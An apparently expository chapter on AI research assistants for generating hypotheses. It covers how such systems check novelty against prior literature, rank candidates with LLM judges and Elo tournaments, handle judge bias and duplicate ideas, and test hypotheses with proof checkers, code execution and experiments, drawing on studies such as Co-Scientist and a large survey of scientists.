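A scientist with limited time should first check the claims that the hypothesis depends on, including those that passed the automated check. There are usually only a few, and reading the original passages takes much less time than running an experiment based on a misread paper.

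## Checking whether the hypothesis is new

A hypothesis that somebody has already published tends to do well when its claims are checked against sources. The earlier work relied on the same premises, so the literature supports them, and if anyone has tested the hypothesis, the literature may support its central claim too. The fish-oil hypothesis had a groundedness of 5/7 when the list of claims included the hypothesis itself. If a published trial had already found that fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome, the score would have been 6/7. Choosing the best-grounded draft therefore slightly favours ideas that are already published.

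Finding out whether a supposedly new hypothesis has already been proposed requires a separate search for earlier papers. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that developers reported a method of checking novelty for only 38% of them.

### How to look for an earlier version

The search starts from the core of the idea, which is the problem, the proposed answer and the mechanism that connects them. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts an idea into up to six parts, such as its research questions, methods and expected results. A model writes separate queries for each part and adds synonyms, because fields often use different names for the same thing.

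Suppose an assistant proposes that "marine omega-3 fatty acids reduce episodic digital vasospasm by lowering plasma viscosity, mainly in carriers of a certain gene variant". Most of this is Swanson's 1986 hypothesis that fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome by thinning the blood, but the two versions share almost no words, so a search that reuses the assistant's wording could easily miss the match. It helps to search once for the problem in plain terms (fingers that lose blood flow in the cold) and once for the mechanism (thinner blood passing more easily through narrow vessels).

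Choi and Song take this further in PaperGym, a system that looks for methods to borrow from other areas of machine learning. It stores each paper's contributions as a problem, a method and a field, and a model restates the user's problem in the vocabulary of each of seven fields before searching. With the same number of results, this raised the average number of fields represented from 5.0 to 7, but average relevance fell from 2.16 to 1.73 on a five-point scale. PaperGym is meant to find inspiration, but the same kind of search should also find earlier versions of an idea in a neighbouring field.

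InnoEval searches for up to three rounds. Between rounds, a model rewrites queries that found little of relevance, broadens those that were too narrow and narrows those that were too broad. Each idea carries a date, so the system can judge it against earlier papers only. A model then goes through the results and extracts the passages that bear on each part of the idea. For the omega-3 proposal, the comparison might look like this:

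| Part of the idea | New draft | Swanson's hypothesis | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Marine omega-3 fatty acids | Fish oil | Yes |
| Condition | Episodic digital vasospasm | Raynaud's syndrome | Yes |
| Mechanism | Lower plasma viscosity | Thinner blood | Yes |
| Who benefits | Mainly carriers of a gene variant | Patients in general | No match found |

Co-Scientist's full review also summarises what is already known about a hypothesis before judging its novelty. A comparison like this is more useful than a score because a scientist can check it and may decide that the gene variant is worth testing on its own. "No match found" is also a safer entry than "new", because a matching paper may be behind a paywall or the search may have used the wrong terms.

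### Co-Scientist's reviewer with and without search

Gottweis and colleagues tested how search affects novelty scores, using 200 ideas from bioRxiv preprints that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without search, Co-Scientist's Reflection agent gave the ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 (95% CI 5.93 to 6.34), which counts as "very likely novel" on its scale. With search, the average fell to 2.38 (2.10 to 2.67), or "trivially modified". Without search, the model seems to have rated ideas as new because they were missing from its training data.

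However, the test included only ideas that were already published. The right answer was always "not new", so a reviewer that gave every hypothesis a 1 would have done even better, and we can't tell how often search makes the agent reject an idea that really is new. The search also had no date limit, so it could return the preprint that an idea came from, and bioRxiv preprints are free to read. A reworded idea, or one from an old journal behind a paywall, would be harder to find. Finding the preprint probably also explains why the correctness scores for these ideas rose with search (see the previous section).

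A fairer novelty test would have the reviewer score the same 200 ideas again, using a search that hides each idea's preprint and everything published after it. Most of the ideas were presumably new when their preprints appeared, so a good reviewer should give them high scores.

### Old ideas in new words

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) reported that experts rated research proposals written by an LLM as more novel than those written by people. The experts had no particular reason to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that LLM-written work was plagiarised and to look for the originals.

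The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' code, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research. A score of 1 meant that a document was completely original, 4 meant that much of its method came from two or three earlier papers, and 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two.

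Eighteen documents (36%) scored 4 or 5, and only two scored 1. Gupta and Pruthi also wrote to the original papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 18 cases (24% of documents). They could not reach the authors for the other six. The confirmed cases include two of Si and colleagues' four published examples. One of these proposes measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which is the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under another name. Every other part of the method has a counterpart in that paper.

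Experts who are told to assume plagiarism are more likely to see it. In four cases, the original authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, and the final figures include these corrections. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show whether researchers' own early ideas would have done better. The new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A quarter is still a lot, especially since the documents that scored 5 had all passed an automatic plagiarism check. In Si and colleagues' version of this check, a model searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and compares the proposal with the ten most similar papers it finds. This removes only about 1% of proposals.

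To find out why such checks miss so much, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then measured how many copies two models could detect:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the original. If they were equally good at this after a search, the search must have found the original for only about 58% of the copies with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of a sample of 36 copies. Real proposals are probably harder to check, because they may mix several sources. Like Co-Scientist's test, this one included no original ideas, so the table does not measure false alarms.

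### Deciding how much overlap is too much

After the nearest papers are found, someone must still judge whether the idea adds enough to them. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs judge this. They took their novel ideas from highly rated papers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, where most reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it. Their less novel ideas came from rejected papers with the opposite reviews and from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote each idea in a single attempt. They assumed that these generated ideas were less novel than the top papers. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which, and judged the generated idea less novel every time.

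Search helped much less here. When the less novel ideas were generated and the six judges rated one idea at a time, five related abstracts changed their scores by −2.0 to +5.2 points out of 100. When the judges picked the more novel of two ideas, the abstracts helped Claude Opus 4.5 a good deal but made little difference to some other judges, and no significant gain was larger than 16 points. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 78 when rating single ideas, which was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Two purpose-built novelty checkers also did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

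This is consistent with Gupta and Pruthi's finding that search is the weak point. Their test used copies of single papers, so finding the original nearly always shows that the idea isn't new. Many weak ideas are instead obvious combinations of known methods. They have no single original to find, so a judge has to decide whether the combination is obvious.

Retrieved papers can mislead a judge in both directions. In one of Sternlicht and colleagues' examples, a judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, then changed its verdict after reading one paper on each concept. In another, a judge recognised an idea as a mix of known components, but called it novel after finding that the retrieved papers did not contain the same mix. The first mistake would lead a judge to reject hypotheses like Swanson's, which always join two published findings. A paper on fish oil and blood viscosity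 and another on viscosity in Raynaud's patients support the premises of his hypothesis, but neither links fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. The judge should therefore be told to check whether any single paper makes the whole connection.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than search did. One prompt included a sentence stating that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted that sentence, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a generated idea, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points. A judge that changes its verdict this often can't be reliable under both prompts, whatever the right answers are. The deletion had much less effect on GPT-5.4 when people had written both ideas, so a judge can look more consistent in a test on published papers than it will be on a hypothesis generator's output.

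LLM judges may also be too generous to ideas from other models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model-written research questions with questions reconstructed from 746 computer-science papers. LLM judges preferred the model-written questions, and more strongly when they saw both kinds side by side. Part of this preference comes from the scoring, which compares the best of five model-written questions with a single question from a paper. But human experts preferred the questions from the papers, and found many of the model-written ones too narrow or too close to one source paper.

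A model can also give convincing reasons for a poor judgement of novelty. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had already judged. The models gave much the same reasons as the experts but often quite different scores.

InnoEval's results are more encouraging. Three setups using the same underlying model predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected each of 217 ideas. A plain prompt was right for 40.6% of them, simple retrieval for 42.4%, and the full system for 75.6%. However, this is only a rough test of novelty, because conferences also reject new ideas for weak experiments and accept modest ones that are well executed. The full system also adds five simulated reviewers with different backgrounds, and accuracy fell when Qiao and colleagues removed them, so the gain did not come from better search alone. On 60 of the ideas,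 the system's novelty scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 with those of human experts, which is strong enough to help sort a long list but too weak to justify rejecting a single hypothesis.

### When two judges disagree about what exists

Choi's ShadowMiner labels each hypothesis "new", "exists" or "unclear". It retrieves the three most similar papers, and a panel of up to three models votes on whether those papers already cover the idea. The panel labelled 74 of 103 hypotheses "new" and 26 "exists". Choi then gave the same hypotheses and papers to another model, OpenAI's o3, whose labels matched 66 of the 74 "new" labels but only 2 of the 26 "exists" labels.

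The panel's and o3's labels matched for 66% of the hypotheses, but about 56% would have matched by chance because both labelled most hypotheses "new". If ShadowMiner discarded every hypothesis labelled "exists", it would remove 26 using the panel's labels and four using o3's, with only two in common.

A similarity score would remove the need for the vote. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, bases 70% of its novelty score on how much an idea differs from retrieved papers and 30% on a model's own estimate. But in ShadowMiner, the average similarity to the closest retrieved paper was 0.657 for hypotheses labelled "exists" and 0.613 for those labelled "new". The small gap could mean that similarity is a poor guide to novelty, that the labels are wrong, or both.

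Choi's data also suggest that novelty may conflict with the goal of anticipating later research. In a backdated test, 12 of 21 hypotheses labelled "exists" (57%) matched a later paper, compared with 24 of 71 labelled "new" (34%). The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). With o3's labels, the difference was in the same direction (3 of 4 compared with 29 of 78, p = 0.130), but four "exists" cases are far too few to add much evidence.

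Fairly ordinary explanations are possible. An idea close to existing work probably belongs to a busy field, where somebody is likely to publish something similar again. One of the panel's models came out in April 2026, so it may also have been trained on some of the later papers and labelled matching hypotheses "exists" for that reason. That can't explain the result with o3, whose training data ends in 2024. A match with a later paper shows only that someone pursued the idea, which may still be false.

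If the pattern is real, a developer who tunes a system to match later papers will tend to get safer, less original hypotheses. A strict novelty filter, however, could discard ideas that other researchers will soon find worth pursuing. Showing a scientist the nearest papers alongside each hypothesis is therefore better than including novelty in an overall score. ShadowMiner's overall score is the average of five ratings out of 5, with novelty counting as 5 for "new" and 1 for "exists", so changing that one unstable label moves the score by 0.8 points.

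## Ranking candidates and choosing which to test

An assistant can write far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. In its cancer project, Co-Scientist could choose from 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or more than 78,000 possible pairs. Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists the 30 highest-ranked candidates for one leukaemia. The oncologists picked five to test in the laboratory, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Setting the goal took an expert under an hour, and the final review took about three hours.

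That experiment could include only drugs ranked in the top 30, so the ranking limited what the project could discover. The result also can't show how good the ranking was, because nobody tested a sample of low-ranked drugs for comparison.

### Scores, votes and comparisons

The simplest way to rank hypotheses is to have an LLM judge give each one a mark out of ten and sort the list. This takes one call per hypothesis. The trouble is that LLM judges tend to give nearly everything a fairly good mark, like the validity grades close to 5 out of 5 in Choi and Song's experiment, so many hypotheses tie. (A groundedness score can take the place of the mark, with the limits described earlier.)

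A designer can also ask several judges and average their marks or take a majority vote. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then averaging k judges reduces error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent judges, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

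LLM judges agree with each other a good deal. In *HypoKG* (2026), a study of biomedical hypothesis generation, two judges scored 13,200 hypotheses. They agreed most on whether an experiment could test the hypothesis (a correlation of 0.839) and least on whether its claims were in proportion to the evidence (0.668), the criterion closest to hallucination. High agreement could mean that both judges are right or that they share mistaken preferences. Only comparing their scores with human experts' judgments or experimental results can show which.

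The third method is to show the judge two hypotheses and ask which is better, so that it can't give both the same safe mark. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 435 for 30 hypotheses and 44,850 for 300. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, report that Robin, a system that generates hypotheses and analyses experimental data, compares all pairs in this way. It then fits a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each hypothesis a strength s so that

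P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A tournament aims for a similar ranking with far fewer comparisons.

### How an Elo tournament works

Co-Scientist's tournament uses Elo ratings. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, their ratings R_A and R_B give A an expected score of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how far a single match can move a rating. B loses as many points as A gains.

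New hypotheses in Co-Scientist start at a rating of 1200. If K were 32, a new hypothesis that beat another with the same rating would gain 16 points and rise to 1216, because its expected score was 0.5. If it then beat a hypothesis rated 1300, against which its expected score was 0.38, it would gain about 20 points and reach 1236. If it lost that second match instead, it would drop by about 12 points, to 1204.

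Elo ratings represent quality on a single scale. If a judge prefers A to B because A is more novel, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C has better support, no set of ratings can fit all three results. Ratings also depend on which hypotheses are compared. Co-Scientist gives priority to new and highly ranked hypotheses when choosing matches, which saves computation, but a good hypothesis that loses its first match may get few chances to raise its rating.

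### What Co-Scientist's ratings show

Gottweis and colleagues tracked ratings across 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They split each goal's hypotheses into ten groups, from the earliest 10% to the latest. Both the best rating and the average of the ten best rose as Co-Scientist spent more time computing, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses ended up with higher ratings than those from several other models.

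However, these ratings come from the system's own judge, and they can rise without the hypotheses becoming any truer. Lessons from earlier debates go into the other agents' prompts, so if the judge favours elaborate mechanisms, later hypotheses will probably contain more of them and win more matches.

Results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers, offer one reply to this objection. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, even when compared only with other answers to the same question, so the pattern doesn't arise only because some questions are easier. The top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. The ratings are therefore some guide to truth, at least for questions that experts have already settled.

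The experts who had set 11 of the 15 goals also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist did best on all three measures, with an average rank of 2.36 and scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

This is weak support, because four systems ranked without ties must average 2.5, and a mean rank of 2.36 over 11 goals is well within chance. The experts also compared whole systems rather than high-rated and low-rated hypotheses from the same tournament, so their judgments didn't test the ranking itself. Gottweis and colleagues agree that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

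In a larger evaluation, nine cancer specialists gave mostly favourable ratings to 78 of the system's proposals for reusing drugs. But an oncologist had removed implausible proposals beforehand, so these ratings don't test the ranking either.

The evidence is better for the tournament's use of simulated debates to compare hypotheses. An LLM judge can favour whichever hypothesis it sees second. Gottweis and colleagues ran 2,000 comparisons in both orders and found this bias when Gemini 2.0 Flash used a simple prompt. A prompt that had the model simulate a scientific debate almost eliminated it. The debate prompt also improved accuracy when both answers were highly rated, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash it was no more accurate than the simple prompt across pairs in general. This supports Co-Scientist's choice to reserve debates for top-ranked hypotheses.

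### A survey of 6,749 scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared automated judges with scientists on a much larger scale. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's central question and background, and a filter discarded extracts that revealed the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six LLMs then proposed hypotheses from the extracts, and each author received five for their own paper.

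Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

Three LLM judges received the same instructions and scale. Their scores correlated with the scientists' scores at no more than 0.35 on any criterion. Scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the models scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

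The judges also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the model-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support such a gap.

Bao and colleagues then took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one higher than the other, and measured how often each judge agreed. These are percentages, and 50 is guessing:

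| Judge | Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 36 | 43 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 58 | 60 | 53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 40 | 48 | 41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 56 | 60 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 41 | 55 | 43 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct comparison | 59 | 61 | 61 |
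| Qwen3-14B trained on the ratings | Separate scores | 57–66 | 64–68 | 62–63 |

Scoring the two hypotheses separately did worse than guessing, probably because the judges often gave both nearly the same score. Comparing them directly worked better, but the verdicts changed when Bao and colleagues swapped their order or asked which was worse instead of better. The o4-mini judge, which can search the web, led the others by six to eight points on novelty but by only one to three on the other two criteria, so retrieval made little difference on those two.

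The last row shows a small open model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences. It gives a range because accuracy varied by field. They report a gain of up to 27%, or 14 percentage points on average, over the strongest existing judges that score each hypothesis separately. When o4-mini compares hypotheses directly, the trained judge's gain over it averages about two points on feasibility and novelty and five on probability. The trained judge still has a practical advantage, because it scores hypotheses one at a time and their order can't affect the result. Versions trained for a single field did better where there was plenty of data, reaching 69% on novelty in biology.

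Humans do not agree very often either. In conference reviews of 26,731 papers, two reviewers of the same pair of papers preferred the same one 61% of the time, although judging a full paper is a different task from ranking hypotheses.

A judge trained on preferences will also learn the scientists' tastes. The scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true, and novelty and feasibility mattered less than half as much. They also favoured ideas that resembled their own work. The trained judge's prompt included each scientist's own ideas, so some of its accuracy may come from measuring how closely a hypothesis resembled them. The scientists knew that a model had written the hypotheses, and nobody tested them, so the survey can't show which judge is better at finding true hypotheses.

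The survey also found that some kinds of hypothesis rarely reach the judge, such as null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. For example, one team predicted that changing what people see on social media for six months would not alter their dislike of the opposing political party. Authors proposed a null for 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so for less than 0.4%. For 90.6% of the papers whose authors proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. Bao and colleagues suggest that this may be because scientists seldom publish null results, so models rarely see them in training.

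### Newer judges

The LLM judges in the survey date from 2025, and current ones do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from six systems. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about the same as the experts' scores did with each other (0.57). The weaker Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43. Soundness, the quality that matters most for removing false hypotheses, was the hardest to agree on and the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

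*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar figures for 50 proposals from nine systems. Two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the three best LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so a third, equally reliable expert would be expected to correlate with it at about 0.63. The LLM judges therefore come close to an expert but probably fall slightly short.

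Some of the improvement since the survey may come from the samples, because ideas from many different systems probably vary more in quality and are therefore easier to rank. LLM judges also agree with humans more often than chance when they compare proposals directly. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), LLM judges compared model-written proposals with real ones and agreed with human annotators about 77% of the time on likely citations and 72% on originality. Each figure is based on about 60 decisions, excluding ties.

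### Why the top-ranked hypothesis tends to disappoint

Even an unbiased judge will overrate the hypothesis it ranks first, because the top score usually goes to one that is good and was also scored too high by chance. That scoring error won't help the hypothesis when it is tested in an experiment.

Suppose the true quality of hypotheses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds a random error of the same size. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of ten values from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of ten hypotheses appears to be 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2 above average. Half of the variance in the scores comes from error, so the expected true quality of that hypothesis is only half as high, or 1.1. A perfect judge would pick a hypothesis with an expected quality of 1.54.

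In general, the winner's expected quality is the correlation between scores and true quality, multiplied by the expected maximum for that number of candidates. In the example the correlation is 0.71. The next table gives the result for other judges and longer lists:

| Correlation with true quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
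| 0.71 (the example) | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 0.59 | 0.91 | 1.48 | 1.91 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

Choosing from 1,000 hypotheses with a judge whose correlation is 0.35 is barely better than choosing from ten with the judge in the example. Improving the judge can therefore be worth more than generating more hypotheses. The values 0.59 and 0.35 match correlations reported above, but those were with expert opinion. The correlation with experimental results is unknown and could be lower.

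To reduce this error, a system can put the leading candidates through a fresh set of comparisons and choose using only the new results, since the lucky errors from the first set won't repeat. It also makes sense to test several leading hypotheses instead of only the first. If tests are fairly cheap, adding a few candidates from further down the list shows whether the ranking is any use. (A later section compares ShadowMiner's own scores with the papers that researchers went on to publish.)

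### Biases that extra matches don't remove

Running more matches averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every match. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) lists three common biases, towards hypotheses in a particular position, longer hypotheses and conventional ones. The bias towards conventional hypotheses could remove exactly the ideas that a scientist wanted the assistant to find. The paper reports that a score calculated from a model's own word probabilities ranks hypotheses better than asking the model for a verdict. However, it tests whether a model can recognise the hypothesis that researchers actually pursued, which may not have been the best one.

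Judges can also favour text from their own model family. *IdeaScientist* found that this preference was negligible in Qwen3.6-27B but larger in a Claude model that was otherwise among the best judges, so designers have to measure it for each judge. The preference for model-written research questions that Sinhahajari and colleagues found was stronger when judges compared questions directly, because they tended to break ties in favour of the model-written ones. On 50 samples, two experts agreed 60% of the time, but an expert and an LLM judge agreed as little as 22% of the time.

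Position bias is the easiest to handle. The system runs each comparison in both orders and counts it as a draw if the verdict changes. Rewriting all hypotheses to a similar length and format should reduce bias towards longer text, but it can introduce errors.

Experts can also write the marking criteria before they see any output, so that fluent text can't influence what counts as good. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tried this with research papers written by AI agents. The criteria covered about 97% of the major weaknesses that experts later found when reviewing the papers, and the automated marking agreed with the experts on about 80% of those. Criteria for a hypothesis would probably be harder to write, because there are no results to examine.

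### Duplicates and loss of variety

The top five hypotheses in a ranked list can all be the same idea. Testing all five would cost five times as much as testing one, and the scientist would learn little more. To remove duplicates, a system needs a rule for deciding when two hypotheses are the same, and the choice of rule makes a large difference.

Two rival hypotheses can share most of their words but need different trials. For example, one might be that fish oil lowers blood viscosity and so lets more blood reach the fingers, and the other that drinking more water does this.

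Byun and colleagues built pairs like this to compare three rules. Their system explains unexpected experimental findings with chains of cause and effect. They made edited copies of its hypotheses, then checked whether each rule called the copy a different mechanism. One rule measured overlap in words, another compared embeddings, and the third asked an LLM judge with written criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each rule called different:

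| Edit | Word overlap | Embeddings | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same mechanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different first step | 0 | 8 | 83 |
| Different middle step | 0 | 0 | 13 |

All three rules identified reworded copies. But removing duplicates by embeddings or word overlap would often discard a hypothesis with a new first step, such as the one about drinking water. The LLM judge did better, but its answers depended on the instructions. Without written criteria, it judged the hypotheses to be different in only 38% of the pairs with a new first step. This rose to 96% when it had to compare the first step, the route and the outcome separately before deciding.

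The problem looks somewhat worse in the edited pairs than it is in ordinary output, where the rules agreed on 85% to 89% of pairs. Whether a new middle step makes a new hypothesis also depends on the purpose. The step matters little in a trial that only counts attacks, but a great deal in a study of what causes them.

Co-Scientist's Proximity agent, which looks for duplicate hypotheses, has been tested less directly. Gottweis and colleagues found that pairs it rated as similar also had similar quality scores. This doesn't show that the agent detects duplicates, because two quite different hypotheses can be equally good.

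A practical way to find duplicates in a long list is to use embeddings to pick out pairs that might match, then give only those pairs to an LLM judge with step-by-step criteria. The system can then group the duplicates and shortlist the best version from each group, with the others listed underneath in case the judge was wrong.

Removing duplicates can't add ideas that the system never proposed. Bao and colleagues found that models without a reasoning stage produced similar hypotheses, while reasoning models produced hypotheses about as varied as those of human authors. Hypotheses from different companies' models were no more varied than those from one company's models, so adding another company's model may not increase variety.

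Running the system several times may help more than adding rounds of criticism. Byun and colleagues started several runs from the same hypotheses. Without criticism, the runs ended with the same mechanisms, but with one round of criticism, 58% to 76% of matched hypotheses had a different mechanism from one run to the next. Using five rounds instead of one added almost no change beyond this variation. A shortlist from a single run therefore depends a lot on chance, though nobody knows whether the alternatives were better.

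Scientists need to ask the assistant directly for null hypotheses, for example by requesting the strongest case that the expected effect does not exist. They should see that case even if it ranks low, because it can suggest a useful control. Scientists' own preference for familiar, probable ideas can also narrow the final choice, so a laboratory with room for five tests could reserve one for a less familiar hypothesis whose claims passed the checks.

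## Testing hypotheses with data, code, proofs and experiments

Ranking produces a shortlist, but the shortlist still rests on opinions, and mostly on a language model's. An external check can show that a hypothesis is wrong even if every judge liked it. These checks differ widely in what they cost and in how much a pass establishes:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Rough cost |
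|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from its definitions, almost certainly | Whether the statement means what the scientist intended | Seconds or minutes of computing |
| Running a program | A method reached a certain score on one task | Whether it works on other data or at a larger scale | Minutes to days on one or more processors |
| Analysing existing data | Chance alone is an unlikely explanation of a pattern | Whether the proposed cause produced it | Hours of computing or of an analyst's time |
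| Experiment on cells or tissue | A treatment has an effect in a dish | Whether it helps a patient | Days to months, with staff and materials |
| Clinical trial | A treatment helps patients like those in the trial | Whether it helps other patients | Years, and often millions of dollars |

Proof checking is the cheapest check and gives the most certain result, but only about formal statements. It cannot show that fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome. Mathematicians can often stop at proof checking (the first row), but a medical claim eventually needs a trial (the last row). For medical claims, the cheaper checks mainly rule out hypotheses before anyone pays for a trial.

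### From a result back to the hypothesis

A result helps the loop only if the system knows what each possible outcome would mean. Take the trial suggested earlier, which gives patients fish oil and measures both their blood viscosity and their attacks. It can end in four ways:

| | Attacks become rarer | Attacks stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Viscosity falls** | Confirm: the hypothesis has passed a real test | Reject: thinner blood does not prevent attacks |
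| **Viscosity stays the same** | Narrow: fish oil may help, but not by thinning the blood | Redesign: the dose may have been too low to test the idea |

A trial that counted only attacks would not show whether to "reject" or "redesign", so a good test also measures whether the treatment had its intended intermediate effect.

The verdict then goes back to the writing model as feedback, in place of a critic's comments. Writing the table before the experiment prevents the system from deciding afterwards what counts as failure. Otherwise it might never reject a hypothesis, because a model can nearly always produce a reason why a disappointing experiment wasn't a fair test.

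A narrowed hypothesis also needs to be tested on new data. If fish oil seemed to help only women over fifty, that might be a real effect or chance. When a treatment has no effect, about one in 20 subgroups should still pass a 5% significance test.

### What a proof checker can and can't settle

*Reasoning about the Genetic Code in Lean* (2026) contains a small proof that shows the strengths and limits of formal checking. When a cell transcribes a gene, it builds a strand of RNA by pairing each base of the DNA with a partner. Retroviruses can also build DNA from RNA. The paper defines both processes in Lean as functions on lists of letters. Transcription replaces T, A, C and G with A, U, G and C, and reverses their order, because the two strands run in opposite directions. The second function undoes this. For example, TACG becomes CGUA, which becomes TACG again.

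The theorem states that the second function recovers the original for every DNA sequence, of any length, and Lean accepts the proof. Running the functions on examples cannot establish this, because there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences of just 100 bases, and even a billion successful runs would cover almost none of them.

With a checker this reliable, it hardly matters where a proof came from. If a model writes 500 attempts at a theorem, each with an independent 1% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. An LLM judge that accepts all valid proofs but also 5% of invalid ones would accept about five valid proofs and 25 invalid ones. Generating more attempts therefore helps when Lean does the checking, but with the LLM judge it only produces a longer list that is still mostly wrong.

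Lean doesn't check whether the functions describe biology. *Reasoning about the Genetic Code in Lean* notes that in real reverse transcription, the enzyme that builds the new strand may insert a wrong base or jump from one template to another. A claim that retroviruses copy their genes without error would therefore be false, but an assistant could mistakenly cite the theorem to support it.

The definitions could also be wrong without invalidating the proof. If the first function had paired the bases incorrectly and the second had reversed the same incorrect pairing, the theorem would still be true. A theorem would also be true if no sequence could satisfy its condition, because it would then apply to no sequences.

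A scientist who receives a checked proof can skip the proof and read only the definitions and the final statement. They can test the definitions on cases with known answers, such as a short gene whose RNA is in a textbook. They can also ask someone who hasn't seen the original claim to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, then compare that translation with the claim. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, which shows whether the model added any.

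### Running the idea as a program

Machine learning suits automated testing because most of its experiments are programs. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns plain-English ideas into code and runs it. In 2024, three of the team had found that experts rated LLM-written proposals as more novel than human ones. They then found that such ideas often look convincing but prove ineffective when human researchers carry them out.

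In this system, a model proposes ideas for two tasks. The first is to find better ways to train a small language model to solve maths problems, judged by the trained model's accuracy. The second is to speed up the initial training of another small language model. For each idea, an LLM writes ten candidate sets of changes to a starting program, with up to two rounds of corrections if a change doesn't fit the existing code. The system runs the first version that fits and records the score.

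The scores then guide the search for better ideas. In each round, the model sees earlier ideas with their results. It writes some new ideas that combine the strengths of those that beat the starting program, and others that deliberately differ from what it has tried. After ten rounds, the best results were:

| | Accuracy on maths problems | Training time to reach a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
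| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human solution to the maths task came from a student on a Stanford course that set the same problem. The one for the speed task came from a long-running public contest and was more than nine times faster than the system's best solution.

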